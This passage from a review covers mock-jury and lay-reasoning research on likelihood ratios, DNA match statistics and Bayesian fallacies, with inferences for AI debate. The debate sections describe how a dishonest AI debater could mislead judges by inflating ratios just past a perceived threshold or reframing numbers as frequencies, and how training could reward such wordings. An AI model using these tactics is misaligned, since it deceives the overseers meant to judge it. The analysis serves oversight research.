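Suppose a juror accepts a random-match probability of 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a laboratory error and a 1 in 100 chance that someone planted the evidence. By the formula, this juror should use a likelihood ratio of about 91 instead of the expert's 1 million. A researcher who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the juror had misunderstood.

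Participants who ticked levels gave the DNA evidence roughly the weight that their own doubts about error implied. They fell short by about a third of a step on average, which could have been chance. With shoeprints they fell short by about one and a half steps, or a factor of 30. Participants who wrote their own odds fell much further short. Their estimates of error implied a median ratio of 98, but they used 1.5. Doubts about error can therefore explain most of the discounting of DNA by participants who ticked levels, but not their discounting of shoeprints, and very little of any discounting by those who wrote their own odds.

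Thompson and Newman suggest that people also judge whether a type of evidence is credible in general. Television and news reports treat DNA as close to proof, while few people know much about shoeprint comparison. The conviction rate was 24% with DNA and 10% with shoeprints, although the expert gave the same numbers for both. Jurors also have reasons to doubt guilt that are unrelated to the forensic method. Seven of the 17 papers stated a ratio for whether the suspect was the source of a trace and then asked about guilt, but a suspect can be the source and still be innocent, as the Simpson case showed.

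### A possible step between 100 and 450

Eleven papers tested sensitivity, and most found that people gave more weight to the larger ratio. But most of these experiments used just two values that were far apart, such as 50 and 10,000, so they can't show whether people respond gradually to the size of the number or sort numbers into "small" and "large".

The few experiments with more values suggest that people sort likelihood ratios into broad groups. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) had 494 people read a summary of a larceny trial. In the numerical conditions, the expert's ratio was 4.5, 450 or 495,000. People gave more weight to 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. A 2023 experiment by Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen used five values. Average beliefs were about the same after ratios of 5 and 55.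 They were higher after 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about the same across those three. In the earlier alibi experiments by Ribeiro and others, people also did not distinguish 5,500 from 5.5 million.

From this pattern, Morrison and colleagues propose that people have a low response and a high response, with a step somewhere between stated ratios of 100 and 450. They noticed the pattern after the experiments were done and have not yet tested it. A test would require at least two values on each side of the step. Some results do not fit. Koehler's 1996 experiment found no difference between 100 and 1,000, although these lie on opposite sides. Thompson and Newman's participants gave no more weight to a ratio of a million than to one of 100 when the evidence was a shoeprint. In a 2018 study by Thompson and others, people who saw two statements at once and were asked which was stronger could tell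 100,000 from 10 million, although both are above the step. Even then, 18% of those who compared random-match probabilities thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million.

The exact position of the step is therefore uncertain and may depend on the type of evidence. There is better evidence that responses level off above the step, at least when people see one number on its own. Two experiments found no stronger response to ratios about a thousand times larger, and a third found no increase between 550 and 550,000.

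### Does explaining the ratio help?

Nearly all the early experiments stated a ratio without saying what it meant, so their participants may simply have lacked instruction. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested this with videoed testimony, which is closer to what a jury experiences than a written summary. The expert compared a recording of an unknown speaker with the suspect's voice and gave a likelihood ratio of either 30 or 3,000. Some participants also heard the expert explain what a likelihood ratio is and how to use it to update prior odds. The background information came in two versions, one making the suspect seem more likely to be the speaker at the outset and the other less likely.

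Many participants began at even odds. If their posterior odds then equalled the likelihood ratio, they could have applied Bayes' rule or committed the prosecutor's fallacy by mistaking the ratio for the posterior odds. The questionnaire may have made even odds more common, because it first asked whether the suspect was more likely, less likely or equally likely to be the speaker, and recorded anyone who chose "equally likely" as having odds of exactly 1.

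The review gives the results without these ambiguous answers. Of the 232 participants who heard the explanation, 7 (3%) updated correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 (0.7%) who did not hear it. If the explanation made no difference, a difference at least this favourable to it would still occur about 6% of the time. Answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy came from 31 (13%) of those who heard the explanation and 47 (17%) of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding.

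More than 80% of each group neither updated correctly nor committed the fallacy. Most people gave more weight to a likelihood ratio of 3,000 than to one of 30, but less than full weight to either. A better explanation might have helped more. The video used an example ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case, and its first worked example started from prior odds of 1, where the fallacy gives the right answer.

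Participants who thought more highly of the expert's testimony also had higher effective ratios, which suggests that some of them understood the number but chose not to accept all of it. Morrison and colleagues recommend that future experiments ask participants both what odds they now believe and what odds they would get by applying Bayes' rule to the expert's ratio. The answers would show whether a low effective ratio comes from confusion or from distrust. A judge of an AI debate could properly discount a ratio of 3,000 because they doubted the debater, but not because they didn't know what the number meant.

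### Numbers compared with words

Forensic experts can also express a ratio in words. The Association of Forensic Science Providers, a British body, has a scale on which a ratio from 1 to 10 is "weak or limited support" for a hypothesis, 10 to 100 is "moderate support", and anything above a million is "extremely strong support". People under-weight evidence in either form, and neither has consistently brought them closer to Bayes' rule.

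Words do worse than numbers when the evidence is weak. Martire and colleagues found that a ratio of 4.5 made people slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, as it should. When the expert instead said that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt, people tended to become less inclined to think so. Reading weak support for a hypothesis as evidence against it is called the *weak-evidence effect*. A second experiment, with 411 people, tested weak evidence of both guilt and innocence and found the effect only for guilt. Martire and colleagues think expectations may explain the difference. Jurors who expect a prosecution expert to report something impressive could think less of the whole case when they hear that the support is weak.

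In a 2014 experiment by Martire and several of the same researchers, 64% of the people who read a weak verbal statement showed the effect. The figure was 32% among those who also saw the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges, 38% when the expert marked a position on an unnumbered line, and 13% among people who read a numerical ratio. Some of that 13% may be noise, since about 7% of Thompson and Newman's participants thought the defendant less likely to be guilty after hearing evidence that was never described as weak. But noise cannot explain the gap between 13% and 64%, so numbers have a clear advantage over words alone here.

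At first sight, people seem less prone to the prosecutor's fallacy when an expert describes the strength of the evidence in words rather than numbers. Thompson and Newman showed participants two statements of the fallacy. For example, if the expert had said that the results were 100 times more likely if the DNA came from the suspect than if it came from a random person, the first statement was that the DNA was 100 times more likely to have come from the suspect. The second was that there was only one chance in 100 that it came from anyone else. Among people who had read a numerical likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one of these as a correct interpretation of the testimony, compared with 78% of people given a random-match probability and 26% of people given words.

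But the fallacious statements contained numbers and resembled the numerical testimony. Participants were most likely to accept whichever statement sounded most like their own expert's testimony. People who had read "very strong support" had seen nothing that resembled a statement about one chance in a million. Morrison and colleagues warn that the task may have produced the result, because participants may have agreed to familiar wording without noticing that its meaning had changed. The advantage of words largely disappeared in the 2021 experiment by Bali and others, which supports this warning. So does the difference in results between experiments that ask people to assess a statement and experiments that look for the fallacy in people's own estimates.

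| Experiment | Sign of the fallacy | Numerical ratio | Random-match probability | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Newman, 2015 | Accepting at least one of two fallacious statements | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali and others, 2021 | Failing to reject a fallacious statement | 93% | 74% | 84% |
| Nance and Morris, 2002 | Giving the estimate that the fallacy predicts | 8% | 2% | – |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2025 | Giving the estimate that the fallacy predicts | 13% to 17% | – | – |

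The lower rates are probably a better guide to how often people commit the fallacy unprompted. The higher ones still matter because they show how readily people accept the fallacy when someone else states it, as a lawyer or debater might well do. Accepting it also went with harsher verdicts. In Thompson and Newman's study, 32% of people who accepted only the prosecutor's fallacy voted to convict, compared with 15% of those who made no error. Many people made the opposite mistake and agreed that the evidence had little value because many other people or shoes could have matched. Among those who made only that mistake, 3% voted to convict, compared with 5% of those who made both. These are correlations, and people who already thought the defendant guilty may have been readier to accept a statement that favoured the prosecution.

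Participants rated their understanding of the forensic evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, but nearly two thirds of them accepted at least one version of the prosecutor's error. Training probably helps. In a 1998 study by Taroni and Aitken, 15% of criminal justice professionals accepted fallacious statements from real cases, compared with 32% of forensic science students and 69% of forensic medicine students.

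### What this suggests about AI debate

None of these experiments involved an AI debater, and what follows is inference from how people respond to a single human expert.

Under-weighting partly protects a judge from a dishonest debater who invents a huge ratio, but it also weakens an honest debater whose evidence really is that strong. Suppose a judge gives one of the two answers a 10% chance, and the debater defending it states a ratio of 1,000, which the judge treats as 6. The judge's probability rises only to 40%, so the judge still votes for the other answer. That vote avoids a mistake if the ratio was invented, but is a mistake if the ratio was sound, because the probability should have risen to 99%. Under-weighting therefore favours whichever answer the judge already preferred, which helps only if the judge's first impression was right.

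If the step exists, a modest exaggeration could work better than an enormous one. In an invented example, a judge starts at even odds and treats every ratio below the step as 2 and every ratio above it as 6. An honest debater has evidence worth 1,000 and a dishonest one has evidence worth 50. The correct probability for the honest side is 95%, but this judge reaches 75%, which is too low but still favors the honest side. If the dishonest debater inflates 50 to 500, the judge drops to 50%. The honest debater could not recover by inflating 1,000 to a million, because 1,000 is already above the step. A ratio of 500 would also be easier to defend than a ratio of a million. Training an AI system against judges like this one would reward it for learning where the step is. A judge who sees both ratios side by side might do better, as people in the 2018 comparison task did.

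How a debater words a strong claim might also matter. In Thompson and Newman's shoeprint conditions, people who wrote their own odds gave no more weight to a ratio of a million than to a ratio of 100, but they did respond when the expert said that only one pair of shoes in a million would match. Thompson and Newman suspect that a frequency sounds more like the result of counting than a bare ratio does, which can seem like a conclusion without evidence. A debater could exploit this by restating an invented ratio as a frequency, such as "only one outage in 500 looks like this one."

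The prosecutor's fallacy does no harm when the judge's prior odds are even, as they are for a judge who has no idea which of two answers is right. It misleads the judge when one answer is less plausible from the start, or when the judge has already heard some evidence. In the outage example, a judge who starts at 10% and hears a ratio of 5 should move to 36%, but a judge who mistakes the ratio for the posterior odds would move to 83%.

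The case for numbers is stronger when a debater has only weak evidence. An honest debater who calls a point "weak support" may be less persuasive than if they had left it out, which would discourage the candour that debate depends on. Saying that the evidence is about four times more likely if the answer is right than if it is wrong seems less likely to backfire.

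## What happens when two sides argue over DNA statistics?

Most people in those experiments heard a single expert and had to interpret the number by themselves. In a trial, the opposing side is supposed to point out what is wrong with it. Trials are the closest older institution to AI debate, since two sides argue for opposite conclusions before people who know less about the evidence than the experts do. People's statistical mistakes would matter much less if opponents reliably corrected them, but mock-jury research provides only modest evidence that they do. An opponent can usually persuade jurors to give evidence less weight, but few experiments test whether the evidence deserved less.

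### Two wrong readings of one blood test

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave 73 undergraduates a murder case in which the victim had wounded the killer with a knife. The killer had a blood type found in one person in 100. A detective noticed a neighbour wearing a bandage and put the probability of the neighbour's guilt at 10%, then learned that the neighbour had the same blood type as the killer. The students had to say how far the detective should revise his estimate. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the odds of guilt rise from 1:9 to 100:9, and the right answer is 92%.

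The students also read two arguments, both wrong. The prosecution argued that because only 1% of people have this blood type, there is a 99% chance that the suspect is guilty. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. The defence argued that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have the blood type, so the test only shows that the suspect is one of 2,000 possible culprits and has little relevance. Thompson and Schumann call this the *defense attorney's fallacy*. If all 200,000 residents had been equally suspect beforehand, the test would have raised this man's chance of guilt from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, a hundredfold increase. The defence's argument also ignores the detective's earlier reason for suspecting him.

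The defence argument was much more convincing. Of the 73 students, 68% called it correct, compared with 29% for the prosecution argument. Only 22% saw that both were wrong, and 19% accepted both, although they contradict each other. Half the students read the prosecution argument first and half the defence argument, and all gave an estimate after each.

| Order of arguments | Average estimate after the first | Average estimate after both |
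|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, then defence | 42% | 29% |
| Defence, then prosecution | 18% | 20% |

The two errors pushed estimates in opposite directions, but they did not cancel out to leave students near the correct answer of 92%. The prosecution's faulty reasoning led to 99%, only seven points too high, but just three students ever gave that answer. Two thirds said at least once that the detective should not change his estimate at all. Eighteen of the 37 students who had read only the prosecution argument said this, before they had seen any argument for it. Thompson and Schumann suspected that these students noticed something wrong with the prosecution argument and disregarded the blood test as well. If so, a debater who overclaims could lead judges to disregard good evidence. But the study had no group that read neither argument, so we can't tell how many students would have ignored the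 test anyway.

The experiment is a poor model of debate because neither lawyer explained the other's mistake. An AI debater could reply that the other 1,999 people with the blood type are not wearing bandages. Nobody argued for 92% either, so the experiment could not test whether a correct argument beats a fallacious one.

### The same number in different words

Lawyers also choose how to phrase a statistic. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 other students a robbery case in which a hair from the robber's ski mask matched a suspect's hair. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have matching hair, and that a city of a million would contain about 20,000 of them. The average estimate of guilt was 72% with the first wording and 53% with the second. With the first wording, 22% of students answered exactly 98%, the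 figure that results from the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 4% with the second.

If each student had updated their own starting estimate by Bayes' rule, the average would have been 93%. By that standard, the wording that caused more fallacies also brought students closer to the right answer. But the standard assumes that the hair comparison was sound. An American judge interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* said they would not admit microscopic hair analysis because its error rate is so high. Students who gave the match less weight than the formula does may therefore have judged its value more accurately.

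The psychologist Jonathan Koehler found a larger gap with DNA evidence. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Conviction or Acquittal* (1998), one group of mock jurors heard the match statistic as a probability, such as 0.1%, in a sentence about the suspect's chance of matching by coincidence. The other group heard it as a frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, in a sentence about the chance that other people would match. Times Higher Education reported that 56% of the first group thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of the second. Many in the second group put the chance below 1%. The one sentence that differed between the versions changed both the format of the number and the person it referred to, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. *The persuasive powers of DNA*, by Lincoln, Southerland and Jarrett-Luck, reports the same pattern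 in the verdicts of 200 university students.

Koehler and Laura Macchi offered an explanation in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004). Jurors take the possibility of a coincidental match more seriously when they can easily imagine other people who would match. "1 out of 1,000" brings at least one such person to mind, while with the equivalent "0.1 out of 100" they would have to picture a tenth of a person. This may also explain why a frequency strengthened the shoeprint evidence in Thompson and Newman's experiment but weakened evidence here. A frequency helps the side that offers it until someone multiplies it by the city's population to estimate how many people would match.

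Either side in an AI debate could do this with a true number. One debater might say that there is only a 0.2% chance of these error logs if the update was not the cause. The opponent could answer that a company with 10,000 outages a year would see about 20 such logs by chance. Both statements can be correct, but neither gives the probability that the update caused this outage. A judge who read both would have the information for a better answer, but having such information did not guarantee that Thompson and Schumann's students reasoned correctly.

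### Error rates and alibis

Opponents can also supply information that the statistic leaves out, such as the laboratory's error rate, which limits how much any match can prove. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) summarises two experiments on this. In 1995 Koehler, Chia and Lindsey used a random-match probability of 1 in a billion and laboratory error rates of 2% or 0.1%, which cap the likelihood ratio at about 50 and 1,000 respectively. Mock jurors who heard only the match probability convicted twice as often as those who heard figures that took laboratory error into account, so the extra number moved jurors in the right direction here.

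In 1999, Schklar and Diamond made a cleaner comparison between two versions of a case. One combined a 2% chance of a coincidental match with a 1 in a billion chance of a laboratory error, and the other swapped the two figures. The chance of a false match is about 2% in both, so both give a likelihood ratio of about 50 and should have the same effect. Kaye and colleagues report that jurors gave the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires, although the experiment included instructions on how to combine the numbers. An opponent can therefore raise the possibility of error with some success, but someone needs to know the error rate. The researchers provided it in these experiments. In an AI debate over an unfamiliar technical question, there may be no measured rate.

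A large statistic might also lead people to overlook evidence that has no number attached. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio...*, predicted that a strong DNA result would make people disregard the suspect's alibi. They ran two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. The first had 591 participants and the second 584, nearly all living in England. Everyone read about a murder in which police had recovered DNA from under the victim's fingernails. Some learned that this DNA gave a likelihood ratio of 5,500 (in the first experiment) or 5.5 million (in the second) for a particular suspect. The rest learned only that an examiner was still analysing it.

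Each participant also read one of six alibis. In the weakest, the suspect at first could not remember where he had been and later said he had gone for a walk. In the strongest, he was abroad for a friend's wedding, and border records and time-stamped photographs confirmed it. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the DNA was his, that he was guilty, and that the laboratory had made an error.

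The prediction was wrong. The ratio raised ratings of guilt, but those ratings still fell as the alibi got stronger, and they fell more steeply among people who had seen a ratio than among people who had not. Most of that difference disappeared when Ribeiro and colleagues left out the wedding alibi. Ratings from people who saw a ratio also started higher, so they had further to fall. The ratio therefore probably did not make people more attentive to alibis in general, but it did not make them ignore alibis either. Unexpectedly, people who saw a ratio also thought a laboratory error *more* likely, but they had a match to reconcile with the alibi, while the others did not yet know of any match.

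Ribeiro and colleagues based their prediction partly on a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John, which added a DNA match with a random-match probability of 1 in 200 million to a strong or a weak case. In the weak case, which included a partial alibi confirmed by an employer, the average estimate of guilt rose from 16% to 61%. In the strong case it rose from 47% to 80%. Ribeiro and colleagues took this to show that DNA convinces people too easily. That interpretation is hard to accept, because even if the laboratory produced a false match once in 1,000 tests, someone who began at 16% should have ended above 99%. Participants may have had other doubts, such as whether the DNA had an innocent explanation, but they were plainly still paying attention to the rest of the case.

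### Opposing experts and cross-examination

The clearest test of an opposing expert used fingerprint evidence without statistics. In *Battling to a draw* (2021), Mitchell and Garrett gave 1,716 adults a robbery case. Some heard no fingerprint evidence, some heard a prosecution expert, and some heard both that expert and one of three defence experts. The conviction rates come from a 2025 summary, also titled *Battling to a Draw*, by CSAFE, the American forensic statistics centre that funded the work.

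| Testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Plus an expert on the general risk of error in fingerprint comparison | 58% |
| Plus an expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Plus an expert who found that the print was not the defendant's | 32% |

General criticism of the method removed about a third of the effect of the prosecution's evidence (18 of 52 points). Testimony from experts who had examined the print themselves removed most of it. A debater who recalculates a disputed ratio might likewise do better than one who complains that such ratios are unreliable. Mitchell, quoted by CSAFE, argued that this kind of challenge is much more effective than restricting how the first expert words a conclusion.

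But the participants could not know which expert was right, and the researchers did not score their verdicts for accuracy. The same rebuttal from a dishonest expert would have had the same effect. The study shows that an opponent can neutralise strong evidence, whether or not that evidence is right. Participants who particularly disliked acquitting a guilty defendant were less likely to side with the defence expert, unless that expert ruled the defendant out.

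In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), one side did have the better case. Mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with sound research and one with flawed research. All jurors heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research. Those questions made individual jurors more likely to side with the stronger expert. This is the best evidence here that adversarial argument can improve accuracy, but the researchers aimed the criticism at the expert who deserved it. They did not test what happens when a skilled cross-examiner raises plausible objections to the sound research, as a dishonest debater would.

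Their group results are less reassuring about why the right side wins, because juries were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when the jurors who favoured it talked more about credentials and similar matters, relative to the science. Weak arguments can evidently help true conclusions as well as false ones. According to CSAFE, evidence on cross-examination of forensic experts is mixed overall. *Probabilistic DNA evidence* (2015) reports research suggesting that the effect of DNA evidence is hard to undo even with extensive cross-examination.

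Kaye and colleagues ran the most realistic experiment with numbers. They recruited 480 people who had answered a jury summons in Delaware, showed them a 70-minute filmed robbery trial, and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. Hairs in a sweatshirt had yielded mitochondrial DNA, which identifies people less precisely than the usual kind. The prosecution expert testified that only 1 white man in 5,072 would have this type. The defence expert replied that the FBI does not rule out a suspect whose DNA differs at only one position, because one person's hairs can vary that much. She found nine such near matches in the FBI's database, so she put the figure at 10 in 5,072. In a town with about 29,000 white men, her figure meant about 57 possible sources instead of 6.

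The prosecutor replied that the variation was irrelevant because nobody had found it in the defendant. That is wrong, because the variation affects how many other men the test would fail to exclude. About two thirds of the jurors sided with the defence expert on this question after deliberating. This is a rare example of lay people following a technical dispute about a statistic and reaching the correct conclusion, even though a lawyer argued the opposite.

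Jurors did less well when only one side argued and its argument was fallacious. The researchers had the defence lawyer claim that the match was worthless because dozens of other men could have left the hairs, and 40% of jurors agreed. The prosecution avoided the prosecutor's fallacy, but Kaye and colleagues roughly estimated that one juror in six committed it. Nobody knows how many jurors would have reached the defence's conclusion on their own, because every jury heard the same trial.

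During deliberation, one juror made the good reply that the 57 men would not all be six feet tall and 170 pounds, with a scar on the face. This argument was missing from Thompson and Schumann's experiment. Across all juries, the average estimate of guilt rose from 69% before deliberation to 75% afterwards. A lone judge of an AI debate would have to rely on the debaters to make the juror's argument.

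When neither the jurors nor the lawyers can settle a dispute between experts, the court can tell the jury how the dispute affects the evidence. *LTDNA Evidence on Trial* discusses *R v Broughton*, an English appeal about DNA from very small samples. The experts disagreed over whether the profiles came from one person or from a mixture. The trial judge told jurors that they could reach their own conclusions but should be careful, because they were not experts in statistics. The appeal court said that this only emphasised "the void in which they were left", and that the judge should have told them to disregard the DNA if the prosecution expert was wrong about the profiles. AI debate could have a similar rule, under which the judge disregards a probability chain if they are not satisfied about a step that everything else depends on.

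### Should jurors do the calculation?

Lawyers were arguing about whether to teach jurors Bayes' rule well before DNA evidence existed. After *People v. Collins*, the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed in *A Bayesian Approach to Identification Evidence* (1970) that an expert should show jurors how much a match ought to change their minds. They expected jurors to give such evidence too little weight without help. In their example, a woman has been stabbed to death, her boyfriend had quarrelled violently with her the night before, and the knife bears a palm print that matches his and would match one person in 1,000. The expert would show jurors a table of possible probabilities of guilt before the print is considered, with the resulting probability for each, but would not say which starting point was right. A juror who started at 25% would see the probability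 of guilt rise to 99.7%.

The law professor Laurence Tribe objected in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). The boyfriend might have touched the knife on some innocent occasion, or someone might have framed him, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 covers neither possibility. Because these possibilities are hard to quantify, Tribe expected jurors to overlook them beside an impressive 99.7%. He called this the dwarfing of soft variables. He also thought that a calculation would harm the trial even if it made verdicts more accurate. Jurors would have to put a number on a defendant's guilt while supposedly presuming innocence, and a jury that convicted at 95% would be openly accepting a 1 in 20 risk of punishing an innocent person. The objection about soft variables applies fully to AI debate, but the other two hardly apply because there is no defendant.

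Later experiments fit Finkelstein and Fairley's expectation better than Tribe's. Jurors mostly under-weight match statistics, and Ribeiro and colleagues' participants did not forget the alibi. But those jurors heard one number, whereas Tribe worried about a worked calculation ending in 99.7%. Thompson and Schumann also pointed out that over-use is a better reason than under-use to exclude a statistic. Jurors who ignore it are no worse off than if the court had kept it out, so admitting it does harm only if they over-use it. The same reasoning would favour allowing numbers in AI debate, except that banning them would not remove the evidence. The debater would describe it in words, which the judge might weigh better or worse than numbers.

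An English court tried the calculation at the defence's request in *R v Adams*, a rape case. The prosecution's only strong evidence was a DNA match that it put at 1 in 200 million, though the defence said that 1 in 2 million might be closer. The victim had failed to pick out Denis Adams and said that he did not look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. His lawyers feared that jurors would let the DNA figure outweigh all this, so they called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain Bayes' rule and invite jurors to put their own numbers on the other evidence. This addressed Tribe's worry that soft evidence loses out because it has no number.

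Statisticians have illustrated the case with figures like these. The prior odds of guilt are 1 to 200,000, based on the number of men who could have committed the crime. The failed identification is nine times as likely if Adams is innocent, and the alibi is twice as likely, so the odds fall to 1 to 3.6 million. A likelihood ratio of 200 million for the DNA then raises the odds of guilt to about 56 to 1, or a 98% probability. A ratio of 2 million gives only 36%. On these figures, the two sides' disagreement about the DNA would decide the case, which is very hard to see without the calculation.

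The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors how to weigh the DNA evidence if they preferred not to use Bayes' rule. The second jury received a questionnaire that took it through the Bayesian calculation, and also convicted. The court dismissed a second appeal in a judgment reported in 1998. It called this kind of Bayesian evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment" and wanted jurors to weigh non-statistical evidence in the conventional way. The case doesn't show whether the questionnaire helped, because nobody knows how the jurors used it or whether either verdict was right. The court also had no data on whether jurors weigh a 1 in 200 million match against an alibi any better by common sense.

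In *R v T* (2010), the jury never saw the chain of ratios behind an expert's opinion. A footwear examiner compared a mark at a murder scene with the defendant's trainers, and multiplied ratios for the sole pattern (5), size (10), wear (2) and damage (1) to get 100. His report gave only the verbal equivalent, "moderate" scientific support. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It criticised the hidden calculation and held that experts should not use such a formula for footwear, because the data on the prevalence of different shoes was too uncertain. The court distinguished footwear from DNA, which it said had a firm statistical basis.

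A group of forensic scientists and statisticians replied in a position statement, *Expressing Evaluative Opinions* (2011), and others wrote longer critiques. They argued that a likelihood ratio is a way of reasoning about evidence, which an expert can use even when the data are thin and some judgement is needed. Asking how probable the evidence is under each side's account also differs from asking jurors to apply Bayes' rule to a whole case. On this view, the ruling would make the judgement behind a phrase such as "moderate support" harder to see without removing it. The critics seem right about that, and the court seems right that nobody can challenge an undisclosed calculation. Both points favour requiring a debater who has a number to show where it came from.

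Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object to simply handing jurors a ratio because, even when fully disclosed, it is still the expert's own. They would have experts show how much the ratio changes under a range of reasonable assumptions. A juror who knows nothing about DNA could reasonably answer that the expert's ratio is the best one available, but that is a decision to trust the expert, and it does not follow from Bayes' rule. The approach in *Adams* was closer to what Lund and Iyer ask for, because jurors supplied their own numbers for everything but the DNA, but the court thought jurors could not manage it.

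### Where the comparison with AI debate breaks down

None of these experiments or cases involved AI, so what follows is inference. The two settings are most alike in the judge's position. In both, someone who cannot check a number hears two sides with reasons to present it differently, and may have to decide between experts on a question that neither side can make simple.

In English courts, an expert witness's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side paying the fee, and lawyers must not knowingly mislead the court. People sometimes break these rules or make honest mistakes, but the rules give them a reason to correct a wrong statistic even when it helps their own side. An AI debater usually has no such reason, because its reward depends only on the verdict.

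Courts also screen evidence before jurors hear it. The judge who would exclude hair analysis once asked a firearms expert for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. The judge let him point out similarities between the marks on a bullet and the gun, and say that a match was more likely than not, but nothing stronger. A debate could have a similar filter, but whoever ran it would need to know enough to recognise a bad number, which legal training does not guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues describe *R v Keir*, an Australian murder trial in which an expert testified that a DNA profile from some bones was 660,000 times more likely if they came from a child of the missing woman's parents. The trial judge told the jury that there was a 660,000 to 1 chance that the bones were hers, and an appeal court ordered a new trial.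 Concern about cases like this led the Royal Statistical Society to start working with the legal profession, and it now helps produce a guide to statistics for advocates.

A criminal trial also requires much more certainty than a debate does. In an imprecise estimate, Kaye and colleagues found that jurors who had deliberated were equally likely to convict or acquit when their stated probability of guilt was about 76%. The judge of a debate between two answers picks the more likely one. A misleading number that moved someone from 30% to 60% would therefore reverse the result of a debate, but would usually not lead to a conviction.

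The most important difference between trial lawyers and AI debaters is probably training. A trial lawyer sees relatively few verdicts, rarely learns what caused them, and could spend a career without noticing that "0.1%" works better than "1 in 1,000". An AI debater in training might receive a reward after each of many thousands of debates. If one wording wins slightly more often, reinforcement learning will make it more common, even if nobody knows why it works. Koehler found his two sentences without such training, and they moved the share of near-certain jurors from 10% to 56%. The opposing debater would be learning too, and might learn to restate the figure as the number of other people who would match. Thompson and Schumann similarly suggested that lawyers worried about the prosecutor's fallacy could counter it with another fallacy. In their experiment, students who heard both fallacies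 gave an average answer of about 25%, when the right answer was 92%.

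## Does laying out the calculation help people combine evidence?

Thompson and Schumann's students had all the numbers they needed to reach 92%, but nobody showed them how the numbers fit together. The best evidence that explicit calculation can help comes from experiments in which researchers do show people this. People then reach the right answer several times as often, though many still get it wrong. Nearly all of these experiments test whether people understand what a number means or can calculate correctly from the numbers supplied. Because researchers usually supply correct numbers, few experiments test whether people notice a wrong one, as a judge would have to when a debater is dishonest.

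### One problem in percentages and in counts

The standard example comes from medicine. About 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer? With percentages, the calculation is:

probability of cancer = (1% × 80%) / (1% × 80% + 99% × 9.6%) = 0.8% / 10.3% = 7.8%

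*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) restates the problem as counts of women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%.

Psychologists call these counts *natural frequencies*. They all come from one group of 1,000 women, so the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is. Saying that 80 in 100 women with cancer and 96 in 1,000 women without it test positive also uses counts, but the reader still has to include the 1% separately, and people often leave it out. When David Eddy gave physicians the percentage version in an earlier study, 95 out of 100 put the probability of cancer given a positive test between 70% and 80%, apparently confusing it with the probability of a positive test given cancer.

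Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Every student worked on each problem twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. The researchers accepted an answer only if it was exactly right, apart from rounding, and the student's written notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with counts. In a shorter version with part of the calculation already done, the rates were 28% and 50%.

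Later experiments found a similar gain but lower success overall. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which, on average, 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and 24% with counts. Counts therefore raised the success rate about sixfold, but about three quarters of people still failed. An earlier stage of the meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs's *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016), covered 90 comparisons from 30 papers.

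Weber and colleagues looked at how people fail and found that many convert the counts back into percentages, then have to do the harder calculation. They attribute this to habits learned at school, where statistics is normally done with percentages. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) studied 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

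People may not realise they have misunderstood. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody who saw percentages interpreted the results correctly, compared with nearly 30% of those who saw counts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the information. So a debate judge who calls a calculation helpful may not have understood it.

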